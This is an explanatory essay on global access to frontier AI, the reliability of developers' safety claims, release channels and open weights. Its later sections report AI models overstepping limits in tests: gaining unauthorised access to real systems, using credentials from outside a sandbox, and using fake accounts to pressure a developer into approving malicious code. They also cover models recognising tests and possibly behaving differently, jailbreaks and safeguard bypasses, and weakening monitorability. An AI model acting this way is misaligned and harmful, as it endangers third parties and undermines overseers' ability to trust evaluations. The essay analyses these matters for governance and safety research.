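# Broad global access to frontier AI, confidence in developers' safety claims, and the case for international regulation

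## Access, safety claims and why they conflict

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Many governments and developers want these models to be both safe and available to people everywhere. These aims conflict because a developer has to decide how widely to release a model before anyone can be sure how safe it is.

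"General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, whereas an older system might only have played chess or read X-rays. "Frontier" means at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached, so what counts as frontier keeps changing. This makes laws harder to write, since a company wants to know before it starts training whether a law will apply to it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, uses a fixed threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company can work that out in advance, but the number will become outdated, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese institutions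 led with contributors from abroad, defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold. That definition is better for questions of safety, because a model trained with less computation can be as dangerous as one trained with more.

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a named risk from a model stays below a stated level. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Honest mistakes therefore remain lawful, and they are probably a more common reason for safety claims to be wrong than deception.

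An independent evaluator tests a model and does not answer to its developer. It may be a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or an outside organisation such as METR. Such evaluators do reach conclusions that are unwelcome to developers. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had not adequately supported its rating of a risk as very low. The reviewers worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic had shared, so even an independent evaluator may depend on the developer for the material it evaluates.

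### Three meanings of broad access

People who call for broad access may mean quite different things by it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access down into which parts of a model a developer shares, what the recipient may do with them, and who the recipient is.

In the everyday sense, access means that an individual can open an app and use the model. This access is nearly always hosted, meaning the model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, which can monitor it, change it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use AI each week, but use is very uneven, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Safety rules explain little of that gap,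 which would remain even if a developer lifted every restriction.

A ministry, bank or power company outside the producing countries also needs confidence that the model will still be available next month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost two Anthropic models without warning or contractual remedy after a US export-control order in June 2026. Such institutions may also want a version that the public cannot have. Anthropic offers one of the two models, Claude Mythos 5, only to approved users (vetted access), at first mainly cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. For a country's security, vetted access for its grid operator may matter more than public access for its citizens.

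Access can also mean possession of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can copy, run and alter the model, and no foreign government or company can switch it off. That independence attracts states. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. But weights are of little use without computers that can run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer to run. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also points out that a country with good open models may still want assured access to the frontier for a few exceptional capabilities.

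A single launch can widen access in one sense and leave it narrow in others. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public worldwide, but it limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners and did not publish either model's weights.

### Four kinds of safety claim

The simplest safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, for example that it cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If that is true, it hardly matters who gets the model or what they ask of it. Developers are losing the ability to make this claim. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out such help after testing and released their models with additional safeguards.

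Developers had moved to a second kind of claim, about what their safeguards block. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as training the model to refuse or running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it made a typical safeguard claim that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. In the same announcement, it disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one during a brief period of testing. Claims like this describe how much effort has failed so far, and someone with more time may still succeed.

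Other claims are about how the model behaves unprompted, such as whether it deceives its operators or exceeds its instructions. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the overall risk of this sort to be "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low" for catastrophic risk from misaligned models.

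Evidence that a developer's safeguards work may not show how its models behave without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately left the cyber safeguards off for those tests, so claims about the safeguards on the public product, however well supported, did not cover what happened. It is debatable how much the incidents reveal about the models themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the models in a similar case at OpenAI followed their instructions, and they blame the people who disabled the safeguards and isolated the test environment badly.

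The remaining kind of claim is about how well the developer guards the weights, such as "No criminal group could copy this model from our servers." SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to protecting unreleased weights. The safeguard claim depends on this one, since a thief who has the weights can strip the safeguards out. Publishing the weights has much the same effect. The developer can no longer monitor use and the built-in refusals are easier to remove, so the case for safety has to rest almost entirely on what the model can and cannot do.

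Any of these claims may also be true for one way of accessing a model but not another. The Next Web reports that for eleven months from May 2025, Anthropic's classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Testing the public product would not have revealed this gap.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer that has finished a model can make two mistakes. It can release a model that is in fact unsafe, or withhold one that is in fact safe. Let *p* be the chance that the safety claim is false, *H* the harm from releasing the model if it is, and *B* the benefit that people lose if the developer withholds a safe model. Releasing has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better bet when

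*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm (*H*) would be 99 times the benefit (*B*), the developer should be at least 99% sure of its claim. Nobody can measure *H* or *B* precisely, and the formula leaves out the option of releasing the model to only some people. Still, it helps show where people disagree. Two people who disagree about releasing a model may differ on the evidence (*p*), how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could stop it (*H*), or whose benefits count (*B*).

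The same trade-off appears within a single product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and most questions on biology and chemistry went to a weaker model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work. Changing how readily a classifier blocks requests reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both.

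Release decisions work the same way, with test results in place of the classifier. Better evidence would mean fewer unsafe releases and fewer pointless delays, but the evidence has weakened in some respects. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They also note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability.

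### Who pays, and who decides

A bad release can harm people who have never used the model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to do most of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The targets had no say in how Anthropic released or guarded that agent. Withholding a model harms people who would have used it well, such as a security team that could have found a vulnerability before attackers did. Kembery and colleagues add less obvious groups, including speakers of smaller languages, who lose out if outsiders may not adapt a model to serve them better, and safety researchers, who need access to a model to study it.

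The developers and governments that decide who gets access bear only part of the harm from a wrong decision. A developer loses revenue when it withholds a model and is unlikely to pay for all the damage when it releases a bad one, which gives it some reason to favour release. Its home government answers to voters for an attack at home but hardly at all for a foreign clinic that was denied the model, which gives it reason to favour withholding, at least from foreigners. These are tendencies, and a developer worried about its reputation may well be more cautious than its government. But neither has much reason to count foreigners' losses in full, whether the mistake is to release a model or to withhold it.

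Most of the world is foreign in this sense. Woodward and Rogoyski divide states into "producer" states, in practice the United States and China, and "dependent" states, which are all the others to varying degrees. American producers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese producers include Moonshot and Alibaba. France and Canada come closest to joining the producer states, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below that level because the estimated computation of France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere falls short of California's threshold. Catching up is hard because the producer states control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.

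A dependent state could in principle make foreign developers prove their claims before selling to its citizens, but few have tried. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. Many governments also lack the means to check the claims themselves. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

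Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best-known public evaluators, but its position is precarious. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". Washington dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers have their early access back, but Washington showed that it could ask developers to withhold it. Countries with no such institute have to rely on the safety claims of a few companies and the governments that host them.

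### Three positions

One response is to release widely and correct mistakes as they appear. Tests before release predict a model's faults poorly, so developers discover many of them only once people use it. Delay also does the most harm to people who have no good doctor, tutor or programmer to turn to. China's diplomacy leans towards wide access. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes how China offered free AI to poorer countries while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models.

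Others would verify safety claims before widening access. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Anthropic voluntarily followed a version of this sequence when it restricted its first Mythos-class model in April and released Fable 5 generally in June, after building safeguards it considered strong enough. If a mistake is likely either way, delaying access is the better one to make because a delay can end when the tests do, whereas nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied or undo an attack.

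The third position is to permanently restrict the most dangerous capabilities to the developer or a small set of approved users. The internal Anthropic model that Axios reported on is a partial example, since the company said only that it had no current plans to release it. The knowledge that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts is not good enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

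## Ways of releasing a model and how far each can be undone

A false safety claim does less damage if the developer can stop the harm once someone notices it. The release rule above treats the harm *H* as a single number, but harm usually builds up for as long as a dangerous model stays in use. Suppose the benefit *B* of a release is 1 and an unsafe model does harm of 1 every month. If the developer can switch the model off after a month, *H* = 1, and it should release the model if the chance that its safety claim is false is below 1/2. If nobody can switch the model off and it stays dangerous for two years, *H* = 24, and that chance has to be below 1/25. The same evidence could therefore justify offering a model on a company's servers but be far too weak to justify publishing its weights, unless publication also brings a much larger benefit.

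Developers have four main channels to choose from, listed here from the most closed to the most open.

| Channel | Who gets what | What the developer can see | If a mistake comes to light later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff, and sometimes contractors, use the model on the developer's own systems | Everything it chooses to log | It can stop, retrain or delete the model, but cannot recover stolen weights |
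| Vetted access | Approved organisations use a hosted model, often with fewer safeguards | Requests, answers and the partner's identity, for as long as it keeps records | It can cut off one partner or all of them, but partners keep what they have already learned |
| General hosted access | Anyone in a served country can use the model behind safeguards | The same kind of records, from far more people whom it knows less well | It can tighten safeguards, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but cannot take back past answers |
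| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing about use on other people's machines | It can publish a corrected version, which nobody has to adopt |

### Internal use and vetted access

Every model is first used internally, when outsiders may not know it exists. Fortune learned of Anthropic's first Mythos-class model in March 2026 through a data leak, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The developer has the most control at this stage, but hardly anyone else can notice a mistake. A model in internal use can still reach the outside world. The Claude models that gained access to other people's systems did so during tests.

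Vetted access adds outside users whom the developer has chosen. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives the maintainers of important software a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have tools of the same quality. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic were all American and included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. Flaws are now found faster than people can verify, report and patch them.

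On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

It is hard to establish which organisations outside the United States can now use the restricted models. Anthropic did not name the countries or the new partners when it announced the expansion. The US order of June 2026 cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while Cisco and some other early testers kept a preview version, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Washington lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but that did not oblige Anthropic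 to readmit any particular partner. A government may have to ask its power grid operator whether the operator has access.

Vetting also scales badly. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and in June it had about 200 partners. It could approve applicants faster, but each new partner is another place where an insider or a thief might misuse the model.

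### One model, two access regimes

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched a public product, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, from the same underlying model.

Classifiers screen Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal, which makes it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously.

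The cyber classifiers cover whole attacks, including reconnaissance and movement between machines on a network. In biology, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It widened the block to most of the subject partly because of a test on a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

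Anthropic can lift these safeguards one subject at a time. Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned the reverse for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Everyone else gets Fable, which performs about as well as Mythos in the great majority of sessions, where no classifier is triggered.

Anthropic also began to keep all business traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. An attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless, and a jailbreak may circulate for weeks before the company hears of it. With records, staff can look back and see who used the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. This monitoring makes hosted access correctable,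 but it also exposes customers' work to the developer, and a foreign ministry or bank may still be reluctant to leave a month of its requests with an American company.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and similar behaviour, and reasonably inferred that Fable 5 would behave much the same because they share an underlying model. Protection against misuse does not carry over in the same way, because for Mythos 5 it depends mostly on whether Anthropic chose its partners well and whether those partners guard their accounts.

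The timing of the launch raises some doubt about how settled the safeguard claim was. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough for general access. A week later it announced that it had them. Nolan notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing shortly before. Anthropic may have just finished the work that week, and Dianne Na Penn, a head of product there, told Nolan that the reason was greater confidence in the guardrails. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could partly correct safeguard failures after launch. When Amazon's researchers got around the cyber safeguards, for example, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every user.

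Even so, hosted access is not completely reversible. An attacker who has obtained a working exploit keeps it after losing the account. A company that has distilled the model also keeps the distilled version, and could release it without safeguards.

### The case for open weights

A developer that publishes weights gives up all of this control, so it needs a good reason to do so. Some of the best reasons concern people whom hosted products serve badly or not at all.

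Suppliers cannot switch off an open-weight model that users run themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that users can also keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it to stay the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. These are strong examples of the value of ownership, but a model small enough for a phone is far less capable than frontier models. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models would not affect such projects.

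Releasing the weights also allows outside scrutiny. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires them. How much outsiders can learn depends on what else the developer publishes. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-source AI as including the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, researchers can still examine a model's weights, but they may not be able to find out where it acquired a dangerous skill.

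Open models are also cheap. AISI compared two models of similar ability on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.28. Some American companies already use open models. The coding company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work, according to Fortune (2026).

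A company can still become dependent on an open-weight model, even though nobody can switch it off, because products built around it may be hard to move to another model. Open weights can also come with conditions. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the restrictive licence that Moonshot attached to Kimi K3. Such a licence can restrain businesses that fear a lawsuit, but it will do little to deter criminals.

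### Why nobody can recall open weights

A model's weights are files, and once other people have copied them, the developer cannot delete the copies or know how many there are. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version. Careful users will probably switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old version.

Most safeguards are lost as well. Classifiers and account monitoring are separate from the model, so someone who runs the model independently can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can train the model further on examples of it complying with harmful requests, and AISI says this kind of safeguard is often easy to reverse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without further training, by trying again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive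 cyber work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and published as open weights on 4 November. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

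Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts by giving the model a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Presumably hacking and programming require many of the same skills, so removing more would have damaged Moonshot's main product.

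Keeping a model from learning a skill is still a better safeguard for open weights than training it to refuse. A user cannot easily unlock a skill the model never learned, though someone with suitable data and enough computing power could try to teach it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Publishing weights is less dangerous if the model is well behind the hosted ones, because defenders have had time to use the better models first. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out. The lag will keep growing until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

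For hacking, the lag appears to be longer. AISI put it at 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated 6–7 months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 to vetted partners. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same.

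A reasonable summary is that open models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. Both figures measure the lag behind closed models that were already available outside the developer. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably greater.

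Freely available models can improve quickly even if their lag behind the leading models stays steady. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the leading models did so on 20. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. K3.1 Pro's weights came out little more than three months after K3's. A test of an open model establishes what it can do that day, but others with enough computing power can train it further.

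### The marginal-risk argument

Moonshot justified its release by comparing the model with what was already available. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker in this respect than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This reasoning is known as the marginal-risk argument. It holds that a release matters only for the harm it adds to what people could already do. If *A* is the set of tools that attackers already have and *R*(*A*) is the harm to expect from them, the marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is

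*R*(*A* with *m*) − *R*(*A*).

This is a good argument. If attackers already have an equally good tool, withholding a model protects almost nobody and keeps the model from honest users. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. Many of these teams will never be Glasswing partners.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a much more dangerous release. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had become an open model in April 2026, because attacks would have increased sooner but the risk would not have changed in kind. Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which in Lambert's view had reached the same level, with little visible harm more than a month after release. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October,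 Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it".

That wave is difficult to interpret, because defenders who look for flaws to fix them also produce disclosures. A flaw alone is also not enough to cause harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but as Lambert says, an attacker would still have to plant such a site and carry out other steps. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out only in November, was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests, so the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may have come too early to show much.

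How much risk a release adds also depends on what counts as already available. Closed models are a poor baseline, because an attacker using Fable 5 has to get past its classifiers, while an attacker using K3.1 Pro does not. Other open models are a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, according to Constantin. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without Moonshot's cuts, but the released version did not. The released version still scored more than twice as high as Moonshot's own open model from July.

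A deeper problem with the argument is that small risks add up when many developers use it. Suppose that ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a disastrous attack by half a percentage point. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they add five points. Every release raises the baseline against which the next is judged, so a developer that looks only at its own addition never has to consider the total.

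When two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that its own release will add no risk once the other's is out, even though the two together add a great deal. Measuring both releases against a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had at the start of a given year, would reveal the combined increase. But it would also hold a developer responsible for harm that others had already made possible. And if only one developer accepted such a baseline, it would give up the benefits of release while its rivals supplied the same capability anyway.

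## What evidence stands behind a developer's safety claim

The rule for releasing a model depends on *p*, the chance that the developer's safety claim is false. Developers estimate that chance from tests, break-in attempts, usage records and outside reviews. Each kind of evidence supports the claim only if a further assumption holds. For example, a model's failure on a test is evidence of low ability only if the testers got the model to do its best. People who dispute a safety claim usually accept the test results and disagree about the assumptions.

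### Capability tests

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer gives it tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program. A model that breaks into a realistic test network can break into networks of that kind, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it poor tools. Further training may also soon make the result obsolete, as happened with Kimi K3.

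A test also stops being useful once a model completes nearly all of it, because a more capable model would score about the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached this point.

Developers then have to fall back on softer evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

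By the summer there was less room for error. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Although METR had seen extensive private data this time, readers cannot check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different view.

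### Attempts to break safeguards

For a claim about safeguards, the usual evidence is that skilled people tried to get past them and failed. Simple statistics show how much such a result can establish. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts to jailbreak a model, and that each attempt has the same chance *q* of success. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *q* that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

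(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If 10,000 attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate, *q*, is about 3 in 10,000. If *q* were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

A popular model receives an enormous number of requests, so even a low success rate can add up. A rate of three in 10,000 would produce 30,000 successes over 100 million similar attempts. The true number could also be zero, and the test result is consistent with both. To lower the bound to one expected success in 100 million attempts, the testers would need about 300 million attempts without a success.

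The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If 100 testers each try 100 small variations on a single idea, they make 10,000 attempts but may learn little more than they would from 100 independent ones. The upper bound would then be closer to 3 in 100.

The bound is weaker still against real attackers, because they adapt. They can see which requests the safeguards block and adjust the next one, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. The testers' success rate applies only to the kinds of attempts they made, and attackers can try others. Attackers also share what they find, and once someone publishes a working jailbreak, nearly every attempt that uses it may succeed until the developer blocks it. For a universal jailbreak, the average success rate therefore matters less than whether anyone finds one.

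The effort needed to break the safeguards is a better measure. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an improvement of roughly 40 times. The figures accompanied AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work will deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group can easily put in that much time.

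The calculation also leaves out that the developer of a hosted model can ban accounts and update classifiers, which stops an attacker from trying indefinitely. A clean test record is therefore better evidence of safety for a hosted model than for open weights, which an attacker can probe in private for as long as they like.

### Tests of how a model behaves

Claims about a model's own conduct need a different kind of test, in which testers put the model in a situation where it could exceed its instructions and count how often it does. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for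 Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

Anthropic had made it unusually easy for the model to misbehave, so the 3.1% rate can't be used to estimate how often it misbehaves in real use. A rate that high in ordinary work would be alarming, since a widely used model carries out a great many tasks. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate itself.

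Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

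Developers can also search records of their models' past actions for misbehaviour. Anthropic found the three incidents of unauthorised access described earlier by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident among them while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

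That search is much more thorough, but four known incidents are too few to show how reliable it is. If a search finds all four, the exact version of the formula above gives a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the share of such incidents it misses. That bound may be too low, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers support claims about how safely a model behaves in real use with evidence from behavioural tests. That evidence may be unreliable if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in one, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera.

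Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a figure published with UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models in Anthropic's tests, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

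In principle, Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested could account for the whole improvement over Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 is no better behaved than Mythos 5, and it uses outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios when it suspects nothing but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers would record misbehaviour in 4% × 39%, or about 1.6%, of scenarios, which is lower than the 3.1% that Anthropic measured.

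Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain all of the improvement. The 96% comes from a different set of tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act on the thought. Mythos 5 presumably had suspicions too. Opus 5.5 misbehaved about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although it presumably voiced suspicion less often. If suspicion were the whole explanation, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse, which suggests that some of the improvement is real. But testers can count only the suspicions that a model expresses, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

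One response is to rely less on tests and watch models more closely in use. Developers commonly have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning so it can block harmful steps. This works only if the reviewing model can tell what the agent is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this possible. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

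### Security audits

Claims about how well a developer guards its model weights are the hardest for the public to assess, partly because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. An auditor can compare the developer's written rules with what staff actually do, and the developer can hire specialists to try to break in. Anyone who concludes from a good audit that nobody can steal the weights is assuming that the defences cover every copy, that real thieves are no better than the hired specialists, and that the defences still work after the auditor leaves.

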